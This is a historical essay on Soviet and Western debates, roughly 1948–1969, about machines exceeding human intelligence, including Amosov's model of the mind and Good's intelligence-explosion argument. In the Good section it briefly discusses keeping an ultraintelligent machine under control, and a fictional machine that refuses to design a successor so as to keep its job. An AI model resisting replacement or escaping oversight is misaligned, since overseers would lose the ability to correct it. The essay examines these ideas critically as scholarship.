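# Nikolai Amosov, I. J. Good, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener on machines more intelligent than people

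## The debate over thinking machines in the Soviet Union and the West before 1965

Between 1948 and 1969, four scientists in three countries argued in print that machines might surpass the people who build them. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Cybernetics* in 1948 and kept writing about the dangers of automatic machines until 1964. Alan Turing (1912–1954), a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, proposed in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a questioner exchanging written messages could tell a machine from a person. In a 1951 talk, he considered what would happen if machines surpassed human ability.

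I. J. Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician who worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In a 1965 paper, he described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Nikolai Amosov (1913–2002) was a heart surgeon in Kyiv. In a 1965 book and in writings over the next four years, he argued that science can model the mind and that artificial reason could exceed human reason.

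Wiener named the field of cybernetics, "the science of control and communication in the animal and the machine". Kurek, in *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*, illustrates this definition with a body that sweats or shivers to hold its temperature and a robot vacuum cleaner that turns after it hits a wall. Both use feedback, which means that information about the result of one action guides the next. Applying the same theory to animals and machines makes it easy to think of the brain as a control system that an engineer might copy. The logician Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, recalls that before he left the Soviet Union in 1973, scientists there used "cybernetics" for what Americans called artificial intelligence.

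Soviet mathematicians worked on problems close to Wiener's from the start. In 1942, as Wiener was sending a wartime report on statistical prediction to the printer, he was appalled to learn that Andrei Kolmogorov, the leading Soviet mathematician, had published similar work at least two years earlier. Wiener maintained that Kolmogorov's results had not affected his own thinking, according to *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025).

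### From "pseudoscience" to state programme

Soviet writers at first treated cybernetics as an enemy product. In May 1950 the science journalist Boris Agapov mocked the American excitement over "thinking machines" in the newspaper *Literaturnaya gazeta* and put Wiener among the charlatans of capitalism. Others made similar attacks, and in 1954 the *Short Philosophical Dictionary* defined cybernetics as a reactionary pseudoscience.

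The Soviet military kept building computers throughout the campaign against cybernetics. According to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*, specialists paid lip service to the campaign in their political classes, then went back to work on control systems based on cybernetic principles. They chose their words carefully, because a listener might take even "logical operations" to imply that machines could think. The critics often had not read Wiener. Soviet libraries withdrew *Cybernetics* after Agapov's article, and according to Nautilus, the philosopher Iaroshevskii based his critique largely on Agapov.

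How far philosophers were to blame for the Soviet campaign against cybernetics is still in dispute. Krushanov (2021), in *Towards the history of cybernetics in the USSR*, proposes revising the usual belief that they denounced the field. The campaign was certainly small, at about ten publications, and a journalist began it. But the dictionary entry and Iaroshevskii's attacks make it difficult to clear philosophers entirely of blame.

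Stalin died in 1953, and the Soviet line on cybernetics changed two years later. The July–August 1955 issue of *Voprosy filosofii* (Questions of Philosophy), the official philosophy journal, carried two articles defending cybernetics. Sergei Sobolev, Anatoly Kitov and Alexey Lyapunov, who all had military ties, presented it as a technical theory of information, computers and automatic control, and left out philosophy. Ernst Kolman, a philosopher who had once policed ideology himself, quoted the Marxist authorities and accused the opponents of cybernetics of idealism. The articles are examples of two opposite strategies that Gerovitch, in *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*, describes among Soviet scientists of the time. The first drew a sharp line between science and ideology, while the second translated scientific theory into political language.

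Official support followed quickly. Russian translations of Wiener appeared in 1958. In 1959 the Academy of Sciences set up a council to run a national programme in cybernetics, under the engineer and admiral Aksel Berg, and in 1961 the Communist Party congress declared the field one of the major tools for creating a communist society. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, finds the reversal typical of Soviet history, however bizarre it looks from outside, because the same political dynamics and habits of debate shaped other fields. By the end of the 1960s, according to Gerovitch in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, cybernetics had become a shallow fashion.

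### The Moscow conference of June 1962

The fullest English account of what Soviet scientists thought about machine intelligence in these years is *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, for which analysts at the CIA (1964) read the open Soviet literature up to May 1964. They paid particular attention to a conference on the philosophical problems of cybernetics, held in Moscow in June 1962. About 1,000 specialists attended, and a Party committee was one of the sponsors. Six of the ten reports were closely related to artificial intelligence. The most animated discussion was about the question "can a machine think?", which the Soviet rapporteurs found convenient but not quite correct.

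The participants divided the debate into three questions: whether models can reproduce complex human thought at all; whether a machine can surpass people intellectually, above all in creative tasks such as formulating new problems; and whether a machine can be conscious.

Hardly anyone disputed that thought can be modelled. Conference participants concluded that this was possible in general because machines had already reproduced some human intellectual and sensory functions.

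There was more disagreement over whether a machine could surpass people. Pyotr Anokhin, a leading neurophysiologist, spoke for the life scientists when he argued that a machine can only solve problems that people assign to it, using decision procedures that people put into it. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, and the control engineer A. A. Feldbaum replied that some machines, while solving one complicated problem, already posed and solved a series of other problems by themselves. This answers only part of Anokhin's argument. He could have accepted the examples without giving up his principle, because a subproblem is a means to an end that somebody else chose.

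Glushkov had a more general argument. He treated everything a system exchanges with its surroundings as words in a fixed alphabet. The system's whole activity then consists of turning incoming words into outgoing ones, and studying it means finding the rules of that conversion. Some rules may involve chance, and some may alter other rules over time under the influence of the environment. A computer can carry out any conversion that someone can write a program for, so in theory it can model any thought process at the level of information. Glushkov conceded that the brain's rules might be infinite in number, but he expected a model with enough of the essential ones to behave as a brain does.

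Yet Glushkov thought a machine could be "smarter" than one person, or even a group, but not than human society as a whole. He argued that humanity will always have the more important part in thought and knowledge because people made machines for their own use. As the CIA reports it, this argument has a gap, since the fact that people built the machines may settle whose purposes they serve, but not whether machines or people are cleverer. Glushkov's limit could also allow for Good's ultraintelligent machine, which Good compared with any single person rather than with society.

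The sharpest exchanges were about consciousness. One group argued that people recognise consciousness in each other by analogy: they see others respond to things much as they do, and suppose that those others are aware too. The same inference would apply to a machine that gave the same responses as a person. Their opponents answered that consciousness includes a subjective element, which grew out of human labour and social relations in the course of evolution. Kolmogorov cared less about outward behaviour than about organisation. He argued that a sufficiently complete model of a thinking being would itself be a thinking being, even if it were made of different elements, provided they were arranged in the same essential structure.

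### Materialism as an argument for and against

Both camps claimed to follow Marxist materialism. Kolmogorov gave his version in a 1961 lecture, "Automatons and Life". Berg, Kolman and Pekelis (1968) reprinted it at the start of *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected*, a collection of disputes about the field.

Friedrich Engels had defined life as a form of existence of proteins. Kolmogorov thought this definition was progressive for its day but too narrow for an age of space travel, when people might meet living things made quite differently. He wanted to define life and thought by what a system does. For instance, he held that if we can intelligently discuss the problems of contemporary science with a material system, we should acknowledge that it thinks. Artificial thinking beings are possible in principle under such a definition, and Kolmogorov saw no well-grounded objection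 to them within materialism. He regarded accepting this possibility as the modern form of the belief that life has a natural origin and consciousness a material basis. The argument is strong against materialists who disagree, because they have to explain what the mind contains besides organised matter.

Kolmogorov mentioned Turing's paper in the lecture. He called Turing's question simpler and shorter than his own but thought it missed the essence. For him, the real issue was whether people could create new life, as highly organised as themselves and perhaps nothing like them. Americans relied on Turing more directly. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) recounts that John McCarthy and Claude Shannon wrote of "the Turing definition of thinking" in 1956.

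Some opponents appealed to mathematical logic. Any sufficiently rich formal system contains meaningful questions that it cannot answer, and they concluded that machines work out what follows from the system while people answer the remaining questions. Kolmogorov replied that this argument assumes a person who can answer every question, and that if thinking required this ability, people could not think either.

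Kolmogorov also had to deal with the sheer number of cells in a brain. He called a number small if a person can examine every possible circuit with that many elements. Three two-way switches have 2³ = 8 settings, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign an on-or-off result to those settings, few enough for a person to list. With five switches there are 2³² ways, more than four billion. A number is medium if a person can't list the circuits but can still go through the elements one by one. It is large if a person can't go through the elements either and can only devise a notation for them. Rough examples for a person are 3, 1,000 and 10¹⁰⁰. He held that life and thought involve large numbers in this sense but never infinity, and people might in principle copy a finite system.

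Kolmogorov was still skeptical about the machines of his day. He described a music program that stores about 70 songs, takes four notes from one, finds the same four in another and adds the note that comes next. If the program matched seven notes instead of four, it would copy out a whole song. He said such work modelled only external features. He was also impatient with a speaker at the Moscow House of Writers who wanted to hand medicine over to engineering colleges. Kolmogorov thought anyone who wanted to contribute to medicine had to master it first. Amosov, who came to cybernetics from surgery, met that condition better than most.

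Berg and colleagues began their foreword from the same materialism but reached a different conclusion. Following Lenin, they wrote that consciousness is a function of the brain, but they added that the brain is a product of "the working social activity of mankind" as well as of natural evolution. They argued that people cannot think outside society, just as they cannot exist outside matter, so it makes no sense to speak of intelligence outside society. In their view, a machine acts as it does because people designed it for a purpose, and this would be true even if machines reproduced themselves or built improved versions. If science one day grew artificial organisms with some mental life, they wrote, there would hardly be grounds to call them machines.

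That last step makes the thesis impossible to disprove, because anything that turns out to think no longer counts as a machine. Kolmogorov had complained in the lecture about people who obscure interesting questions by restricting the vocabulary. A better form of the social argument is that language and shared work made human thought what it is, so a device without them lacks something basic. This is a reason to expect difficulty, but it does not show that a machine could never take part in social life.

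Kolman replied to Kolmogorov in the same volume. He wrote that cybernetics studies only the quantitative side of control, whereas the change from non-living to living matter is qualitative. He also cited Kolmogorov's own 1955 encyclopaedia article against him, which stated that machines perform only auxiliary operations for purposes that people set. Kolman had helped to rescue cybernetics in 1955, so one could evidently support the science and still reject the idea of a thinking machine. The historian Kirtchik (2023) shows in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* that many Soviet enthusiasts did the same.

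The engineer Anatoly Dneprov made one of the cleverest arguments on this side in his 1961 story "Game". In it, 1,400 young mathematicians fill a stadium and pass ones and zeros to each other by fixed rules for several hours. They then learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. None of them understood a word, and the organiser concludes that a machine which imitates thinking does not think. Kirtchik notes that the story resembles the "Chinese room" argument, which the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A follower of Kolmogorov could answer that understanding belongs to the whole organised system, so the mathematicians' failure to understand proves nothing.

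In 1964 the CIA thought Kolmogorov's school was gaining the upper hand, partly because Glushkov, who had political weight, took its side. But Kirtchik, who worked in the Academy's archives, finds that the view of computers as "tools to think with" won. Germogen Pospelov, the chief organiser of Soviet research on artificial intelligence, told the Academy in 1986 that artificial intelligence in the literal sense did not exist and never would. Kirtchik (2025), in *Les vues soviétiques de l'intelligence artificielle*, describes the field as moving from the "thinking machine" to the tool of control.

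### Why the state wanted machines that decide

Soviet interest in superhuman machines came partly from the demands of economic planning. According to the CIA, Soviet officials hoped to give machines two kinds of decision, those based on incomplete data and those based on complete data too extensive for any person to absorb. Managing a planned economy involves both. A writer in the Party journal *Kommunist* argued that industrial processes had in most cases begun to exceed people's ability to control them, and that automatic machines must therefore replace even human mental activity there. Many Soviet researchers also believed that slow evolution had left the brain with certain limits of memory and speed. A perfect copy would have the same limits, so they concluded that science must build machine "brains" that surpass the human one.

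In *知能は社会のなかにある* ("Intelligence lies within society"), an interview with the Japanese magazine worksight, Kirtchik connects this to the absence of a free market. Somebody had to coordinate the economy deliberately, and mathematicians and engineers took up the problem. Emmanuil Braverman, a pioneer of machine learning, used very similar methods in programs that learn to classify data and in models for controlling the Soviet economy.

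The same interest may explain the "unusual freedom of open discussion" that CIA analysts saw in the field. They took it as a sign of how much the regime wanted the results, but they were judging by what Soviet journals had printed and could not see what authors or editors held back. *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (2024) describes the general climate of Soviet science as stifling even for game theorists, whose subject was abstract and politically neutral. Still, scientists did contradict each other in public about the nature of the mind, and the subject reached students. In 1962 the Ukrainian Academy's cybernetics council held two seminars in Kyiv. Glushkov led one on the automation of thinking, and Amosov led the other, on biology and medicine, which included human thought and mental activity.

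### The American debate in 1964

In the United States, the debate reached the business press. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) reported three fears: that computers would cause intolerable unemployment, that they would grow intelligent enough to push most people into a humiliating inferior role, and that people would let them make moral and social decisions because their answers look so neat. Burck dismissed the first fear and expected computers to sustain economic growth. To judge the other two, he turned to the researchers.

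Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program that remembered past positions, learned to evaluate new ones better, and by then beat him consistently. He attributed its wins to its memory, accuracy and speed. Much like Anokhin, he held that a machine can do nothing until someone has shown it how. He foresaw programs that would direct one machine to design a second, more powerful one, the step on which Good's "intelligence explosion" depends. But he maintained that people would stay in control because they must understand more than the machine to instruct it, a claim that fits poorly with his losses to his own program. Samuel allowed one exception, a machine that was as complex as the brain and acted independently, but he thought building one about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

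Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology held views closer to Kolmogorov's, though they did not argue from Marxism. They argued that a person is no less determinate than a computer, because genes supply the first program and experience supplies the rest. Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover an important mathematical theorem. With three years left, he stood by the forecast. Marvin Minsky of MIT expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years, but only after very smart people had worked very long hours on them.

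The psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that human thought grows with the person, is bound up with emotion and serves many motives at once, while a program works only on the problem it is given. His argument rested on the individual's development, whereas Soviet critics had looked to labour and history for what machines lack. He warned that shallow motives do no harm in technical work but matter a great deal if computers make social, military or government decisions. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, writing in *Science*, gave the example of a computer that plots a highway from physical factors alone and overlooks the ugliness the road will create. They also worried that military systems would react too fast for the people nominally in charge.

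Burck thought the warnings were valid but one-sided. He trusted competition to keep companies in check, since one that surrendered its judgement to a machine would soon lose out to smarter rivals. That argument could not apply to a state-run economy, where the writer in *Kommunist* was recommending that machines replace human judgement in controlling industry.

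## Amosov's model of the mind and his case for artificial reason

Nikolai Amosov had degrees in medicine and engineering. He was among the first surgeons in the Soviet Union to use a heart-lung machine, and from 1959 he also headed the department of biological cybernetics at the Kyiv institute that Glushkov directed. He set out his theory of the mind in a 1965 monograph, which came out in New York two years later as *Modeling of thinking and the mind*. He developed the monograph's ideas for general readers in *Modelling of Complex Systems* (1968), an 88-page booklet that cost 15 kopecks and had a print run of 20,000.

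Amosov opens the booklet with illness, the upbringing of children and social relations, the hard problems that he thought keep people from being happy. He blamed all of them on people's inability to control complex systems. Engineers have full control of a machine because they know it well enough to build another. Doctors did not know the body that well, and were still arguing over whether disease starts in the nerves, the hormones, viruses or heredity. Amosov suspected that bodies, minds and societies were too complex for the unaided human brain, and he wanted machines to make up for its limits.

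### Levels of models

Amosov called a system a model if its structure or activity reflects, in simplified form, the structure and activity of another system. A photograph and the trace of a heartbeat on film are both models. He defined information as knowledge about a system in the form of a model, and held that knowing something means having a model of it in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. In short-term memory, a model is a burst of activity in a group of neurons, which soon fades. In long-term memory, it is a pattern of connections between neurons that strengthen with use and weaken without it.

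Thinking turns some models into others. The brain holds an incoming pattern in short-term memory, compares it with a standard from long-term memory, and sends on a signal if the two match. Other neurons can receive that signal as part of a larger pattern, so models form levels, which Amosov called "floors".

His simplest example has eight receptors, a to h, each of which is either active (1) or at rest (0). The second level has models A, B and so on, each connected to particular receptors. If something in the outside world activates a, b, d and f, then a and b excite model A, while d and f excite model B. A and B then excite a single model on the third level, α, which represents the whole pattern.

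The same scheme works for sequences. A single receptor gives a 1 or a 0 at each tick of a clock. Each second-level model recognises a string of three digits, and a third-level model recognises two strings in a row, for instance 101 followed by 110. Amosov used this to explain foresight. If an animal has met a sequence often enough, the first few elements excite the model of the whole sequence, and the animal can act before the sequence has finished.

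Higher models cover more of the world, and there can be more of them. If each second-level model stood for a pair of receptors, eight receptors would allow 28 such models, and pairs of those would allow 378 models on the third level. Higher models also lose detail, because matching in the brain is only approximate. If one higher model stands for five similar patterns, that model alone doesn't show which of the five occurred. Amosov thought that complex systems could only be known this way, since no memory could hold everything in full. He also pointed out that different standards of comparison produce different high-level models from the same input, which is what he meant by the subjectivity of thought.

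A rich input excites many models at once, and an animal could not act effectively on all of them. Amosov therefore supposed that the brain has a separate system for strengthening and inhibition, with a central station and a branching network. At each moment, this system strengthens the most active model and suppresses the rest. A model may be the most active because the stimulus is strong or because feelings, which reflect the body's needs, support it. Amosov called this selection attention and considered it the first stage of consciousness. The suppressed models keep collecting information about less important matters in case it is needed later. He identified this background work with the subconscious, which he considered a way of processing information rather than a place in the brain.

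Human consciousness adds further programs, by which Amosov meant ordered sequences of activity built into a system's structure. People can tell the real from the imagined, the present from the past and future, and themselves from others. Before acting, a person imagines the options, estimates how pleasant or unpleasant each would be for themselves and the people close to them, and chooses the best. Creativity combines existing models into new ones, through a search or by chance.

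Amosov supported most of this with diagrams rather than experiments. He admitted that his examples were the simplest kind of rigidly programmed automaton. The eight-receptor network shows that fixed connections can classify a pattern, but it is not evidence for his hypothesis that many more levels and a selection system would produce a conscious mind.

### From modelling people to surpassing them

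Amosov's case for machines that exceed people is spread through the booklet. It starts with the difference between a program and the material that carries it. When someone obeys a spoken order, only the sequence of the air vibrations matters. Amosov concluded that one could, in principle, keep the program of a complex system while replacing the physical processes that carry it out. He described life as a set of complex programs in systems built mainly of proteins, and thought it quite conceivable that technical systems could have the same programs of movement, growth and adaptation. Kolmogorov had argued much the same in 1961.

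Amosov also argued from the limits of the brain. A written description of the heart does nothing until somebody reads it, and each reader forms a different model from the same words. Amosov wanted a working model that runs without a person having to interpret it. Before computers, specialists could each describe their own part of a system, but only a genius could combine the parts mentally. With a computer, each specialist can write a program for one part, and the group can join the programs, though he warned that this was not easy. He wrote in 1968 that this made it possible in principle to create a model "smarter" than its creators taken together.

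Amosov explained "smarter" in two ways. When he made the claim, he meant that people can discover new phenomena in the model that the researchers miss, because none of them could run anything so complex in their head. Later in the booklet he wrote that a smarter system contains more models and more high levels of meaning, and presented this as something he had already said.

The claim is plausible if "smarter" refers to discovery, but then it is quite modest. Suppose doctors join a model of the heart to models of the lungs and blood vessels, and see an effect nobody had predicted. The joint model is smarter than its makers in this sense, but it can't ask a question or notice that the effect is interesting.

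Counting models is more ambitious, but Amosov's own theory creates a problem for it. He held that words can create models of things nobody has experienced, such as hell, and that these can become stronger than models drawn from life. This was how he explained myths. A mind full of elaborate myths might have many high-level models, and by his count it would be smarter than a mind with fewer but truer ones. The definition needs some test of the models' quality. Elsewhere, Amosov judged models by whether people could use them to control the real system, but he left this test out of the definition.

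Amosov also listed three weaknesses of human thought: it is limited, subjective and easily carried away. These weaknesses support his conclusion less than they might seem to, because he conceded that machines would also be limited and subjective, since any system that extracts information simplifies and selects. The only remaining weakness is the tendency to get carried away, and he had doubts about whether learning machines would avoid even that.

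His better argument is about capacity. He wrote that the power of the brain had until recently limited human knowledge of complex systems, but that improved computers might build complex models almost without limit, including models that learn and organise themselves. If a machine could run all the programs of human thought, extra capacity would be a good reason to expect it to do better than people. But Amosov had not shown that a machine could run them all. In the same year, Berg and colleagues wrote that no cyberneticist or mathematician could yet prove that an artificial thinking being was possible, and that nobody could say how to make one.

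Whether artificial reason is possible depends largely on how much of the brain a model must reproduce. Amosov thought it was impossible to copy even a cell exactly, so he needed a simplification that kept what mattered. His rule was to start at the level where the main regularities of a process lie. A model of the organs is enough to study poor circulation, but a model of cancer has to start with molecules. For the mind, he proposed networks of elements that resemble neurons. By his own rule, this model would fail if thought depends on chemistry inside the neuron in ways that a few correction factors can't capture.

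The booklet's boldest idea appears in its classification of complex systems. The cell comes first and changes through mutation. Next is an organism with a cortex, which can organise itself to a limited extent by forming new connections. Human society is third and can organise itself much further because people create things. Amosov put a hypothetical system of machines fourth and credited it with "unlimited self-organisation and spread". The order suggests that machines might outgrow society as a whole, which Glushkov had ruled out. But Amosov did not describe how such a system could arise, and he added that it might never come about.

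Amosov's plainest statement came later, in the abstract of *Modeling of intelligence* (1974). He expected that models with the same algorithmic structure as human intelligence would soon be possible, and that "ultimately these models will surpass human intelligence". The Russian original is probably earlier than the catalogue date of 1974. The article is in volume 8 of the journal *Cybernetics*, and his *Algorithm of intellect and its evolution* (1979) is in volume 15, so at one volume a year the original dates from about 1972. The 1968 booklet contains no claim as unqualified as this. Without a comparable passage from the 1965 monograph or his 1969 book *Artificial Reason*, the evidence for what he claimed in the 1960s is the booklet's "possibility in principle".

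### An artificial intellect to read the literature

In 1968 Amosov did not expect good working models of a cell, a body or a society soon. Biologists and psychologists had collected masses of facts, but hardly any were exact enough to put into equations, and few specialists knew enough mathematics. A model with a few thousand elements would take so long to run that the results would lose their value, because the computer had to calculate how every element changed over each short interval. Nobody had worked out how to turn verbal descriptions into structural models, as the brain does when a person reads. He thought the necessary experiments would take decades.

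Amosov's way around the delay was the heuristic model. Specialists build a working model from their best hypothesis and fill in the missing quantities from experience and intuition. They then compare its behaviour with that of the real system and correct it step by step. Amosov called this a modern form of hypothesis. The method is sensible, but someone who can adjust many guessed quantities may get a good fit from a wrong theory. Amosov advised caution about the results as long as the quantities were approximate and the structure reflected the modeller's own view.

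The "artificial intellect" he proposed was a heuristic model of this kind. It would reproduce the part of human thought that deals with meaning, but not the part that deals with emotion. He expected it to solve the problem of verbal information and take over a considerable share of the processing of scientific literature, which was growing "like an avalanche". It would not be a full model of a personality, because it would have no programs for creativity or will. People would still have to invent hypotheses and do experiments, since models only process information that somebody has already obtained.

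This proposal is far more cautious than the idea of a self-organising system of machines, but it raises a difficulty that Amosov did not discuss. In his theory, feelings help determine which model gets attention. An intellect without emotions would need another way to judge which of a thousand articles matters, and presumably the scientists using it would have to supply one. Near the end of the booklet, he mentioned an artificial intellect on the level of people's creative energy, but only as an example of a discovery that no model could foresee.

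### Machines in the government of society

Amosov's idea of control came from medicine. To cool a patient for a complex operation, the surgical team must adjust blood flow, temperature, gas mixture, blood volume and drugs, and no one can fully predict how the body will react. He suggested trying each step on a computer model first, then applying it to the patient and correcting the model from the result. He noted that Glushkov had proposed running the national economy the same way.

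Amosov thought the method could probably work for society too. People would first choose criteria for judging social systems. He suggested the maximum happiness of citizens, stability (lasting well-being) and the capacity for progress. Researchers would then build heuristic models of different societies, calculate how each would behave under various conditions and recommend the best. If the evidence was convincing, the country would rebuild itself on that pattern, modeling the transition in advance and correcting the model along the way.

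Amosov admitted that happiness was a vague term. He wanted psychologists to measure how outside influences affect how much people work for society and for themselves, how far they satisfy their needs, how much they rest or idle, and the total of their pleasant and unpleasant feelings. He also wanted the measurements to reflect how upbringing can change people. This is a weak point because he had argued that upbringing can suppress natural feelings and implant others, even ones that go against a person's biological needs. A planner required to maximise happiness could therefore train citizens to enjoy bad conditions instead of improving those conditions. Amosov also did not say who would choose the criteria, though he remarked that governments sometimes secure pleasure only for the rulers.

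Much of what Amosov wrote about the risks of control concerned human governors. He argued that they work from crude, distorted models of the present and even worse models of the future. If they also push their plans with great energy and get little feedback, he wrote, the outcome will be lamentable. He thought some ideas can grow so strong that they distort a system's whole picture of its present and future, which in a person ends in mental illness. He warned against declaring any chosen path the only possible one, and said nobody can plan an economy many years ahead because inventions and new needs will change it. He named no government or doctrine, but these were striking things to print in a one-party state with five-year plans.

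Amosov expected machines to help because they would not get carried away. His one stated worry about the machines themselves was that a complex model has to teach itself, and self-learning changes its original programs. He said only that self-learning "can be regulated", and did not explain how.

His general account of control may explain why he was so calm. He wrote that a controlling system need not be more complex or smarter than what it controls. A doctor has no exact model of the patient, but approximate treatment works if it pushes in roughly the right direction, because the body corrects small errors itself and the doctor can see the effect and adjust. It fails in the gravest cases, when the body's own regulation has broken down. This argument is hard to apply to a learning machine, because a patient's body already tends towards health, which is what the doctor wants, and Amosov gave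 no reason to think that a machine which rewrites its own programs would tend towards what people want.

The question matters more because Amosov expected machines to do more than give advice. He thought working models could control things without a human, and he counted this among their new and sometimes irreplaceable qualities. One of his diagrams of society includes computers that now carry out people's wishes but will later have their own connections to people, nature, technology and books. He also held that larger systems suppress the programs of their parts, as a body restrains its cells from multiplying and a society restrains its members. He did not pursue the question of whose programs would be suppressed if machines and people ever formed a single system.

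Amosov also wrote fiction, including *Notes from the Future*, which appeared in the magazine *Nauka i zhizn* (Science and Life) in 1965 and as a book in 1967. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Amosov, N*, a man wakes in 1991 after being frozen, is cured of leukaemia and reflects on a world in which immortality has become possible. That summary concerns medicine rather than thinking machines, so it adds nothing to the case for artificial reason.

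### The reception of the 1965 book and the TAIR robot

The history of Amosov's department, *The “Bible” of the Biocybernetics Department*, describes the Soviet scientific response to the 1965 monograph as "weakly aggressive". Traditional physiologists had just come off worse in a long dispute over Ivan Pavlov's theory that higher mental activity is built from reflexes, and psychologists had begun to treat mental processes as information processing. The authorities did not reject the book, though the department says they certainly would have five or ten years earlier. It probably helped that Amosov was a deputy of the Supreme Soviet, the national legislature, since this was evidence of his ideological reliability. His researchers used the monograph as their "bible" for a couple of decades. This account comes from the department Amosov founded, so it is weak evidence of how many scientists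 elsewhere accepted the theory.

American government translators also issued *One approach to modeling psychological functions, USSR*, a paper by Amosov and others, in May 1965. In November 1974 they issued *Heuristic methods and artificial intelligence problem, USSR*, the first part of a book that he and three colleagues had published in 1973. English-speaking readers could therefore get hold of some of his work, but this does not show that Good did.

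The department tested its ideas in hardware between 1972 and 1975 by building TAIR, which it describes as the first autonomous transport robot in the Soviet Union. Amosov at first strongly objected to the project as a digression, but his colleagues persuaded him, and E. M. Kussul led the work. TAIR was a three-wheeled cart with a rangefinder and touch sensors. Its controller was a physical neural network, with transistor circuits as nodes linked by resistors. The researchers gave it the coordinates of a destination and let it find its way through the park by Amosov's heart clinic, around people, trees and benches.

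In 1975 they presented the results, with a short film, at an international conference on artificial intelligence in Tbilisi. The tests showed that such a network could steer a robot without human help, but also how complicated a natural environment is for a machine. The results convinced the department that it needed trainable networks.

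## Good's ultraintelligent machine compared with Amosov's artificial reason

While Amosov was working on his monograph in Kyiv, I. J. Good was finishing a paper in England, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), that opened with a far bolder claim: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He completed the first draft in April 1963 and revised it slightly in May 1964. The argument that made the paper famous takes up one paragraph. Most of the rest is about how brains store memories and meanings, because Good thought the first such machine would probably imitate the brain.

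### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good's argument has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. This would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.
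5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's claim that the machine could design a better one almost follows from his definition. If people have built the best machine they can, and it is better at design than they are, its best design should be better than theirs. The definition doesn't quite guarantee this, because Good compared the machine with any one person, and a team would presumably build the first one. Several copies of the machine working together might be able to outdo that team.

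Good's argument depends on an intelligence explosion, which does not follow from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Suppose the first redesign adds ten points to some measure of ability, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, but the total gain never reaches twenty points.

This is a serious objection, because designers tend to find the easy improvements first. Whether progress speeds up depends on how fast the difficulty grows compared with the machine's ability. If each improvement is twice as hard to find as the last but makes the machine only one and a half times as able, each step takes a third longer than the one before. If the two figures are swapped, each step takes three-quarters as long, so if the first takes a year, any number of steps will take less than four years in total. Good wrote that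 the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but he did not estimate how fast either difficulty or ability would grow. The AI theorist Yudkowsky later treated this as a question about the returns on reinvested intelligence, and called it an open problem.

The best reply is that each new machine would bring a better brain to the harder problems, whereas human researchers have to tackle them with much the same brains as before. The acceleration also wouldn't have to last forever, since a few large steps would be enough to make machines far more intelligent than people. Good thought there was plenty of room for better design, and guessed that a well-designed machine with 10⁹ components might be as capable as a carelessly designed one with 10¹³, ten thousand times as many. If he was even roughly right, machines could get far ahead of people before improvements ran out, though the pace would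 still be uncertain.

In 1962, B. V. Bowden remarked on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that spending twice as much would produce an ultraintelligent one. He gave no calculation to support this. Elsewhere in the paper, he cites an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one, and jokes that some whales may be ultraintelligent. If they are not, then extra equipment alone does not produce ultraintelligence.

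The documentary filmmaker Barrat says in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the famous paragraph usually leave out the condition about docility. The condition is rather circular. People would need the machine's advice because they did not know how to control it, but they could trust the advice only if the machine was already cooperative. Good did not explain what would make it so. He considered a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job, but he only remarked that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vinge (1993) quoted the condition in *Technological Singularity* but thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools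 of rabbits.

### Subassembly theory

Good built his account of the brain on a theory that the psychologist Donald Hebb published in 1949. Hebb proposed that an element of conscious thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that are all active within the same quarter or half second. While one assembly is active, it inhibits the rest of the cortex enough to stop another from taking over. Good supposed that a familiar word often has its own assembly.

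Good added the subassembly, a smaller and more densely connected group of neurons within an assembly. When the assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. Two assemblies can share subassemblies, which largely explains the association between them. The next thought depends on the senses, the current assembly and the subassemblies still active from earlier thoughts.

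Good's example was a person who can recite hundreds of digits of pi. Suppose the brain has one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9. The current digit can't determine the next one, because in 3.14159265358 a 5 comes before a 9, a 3 and an 8. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the memorised stretch, the last six digits do determine the next. Subassemblies that fade at different rates would record those six digits and their order. The theory could be tested, because someone who recites too slowly should lose their place, and the speed at which this happens would show how long the subassemblies last.

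Good estimated the size of an assembly by borrowing a method of indexing documents on punched cards. Each card has N places for holes, and each index term uses v of them, chosen at random. If a card has m terms, a given place stays unpunched with probability (1 − v/N)ᵐ. The cards can vary most when half the places are punched, so the best value of v/N is 1 − 2^(−1/m). Good took m = 20 from the game of twenty questions, which makes v/N about one thirtieth. By analogy, a word would occupy about a thirtieth of the neurons in the cortex. He admitted that this figure was not much better than a guess.

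The theory also gave Good a way to describe meaning. For a particular listener, the meaning of a statement is its effect on what they are likely to think next, and physically it is the set of subassemblies that the statement leaves active. As a first approximation, he measured the effect on each assembly A as

log [P(A | the listener hears that the statement is true) / P(A | the listener hears that it is false)]

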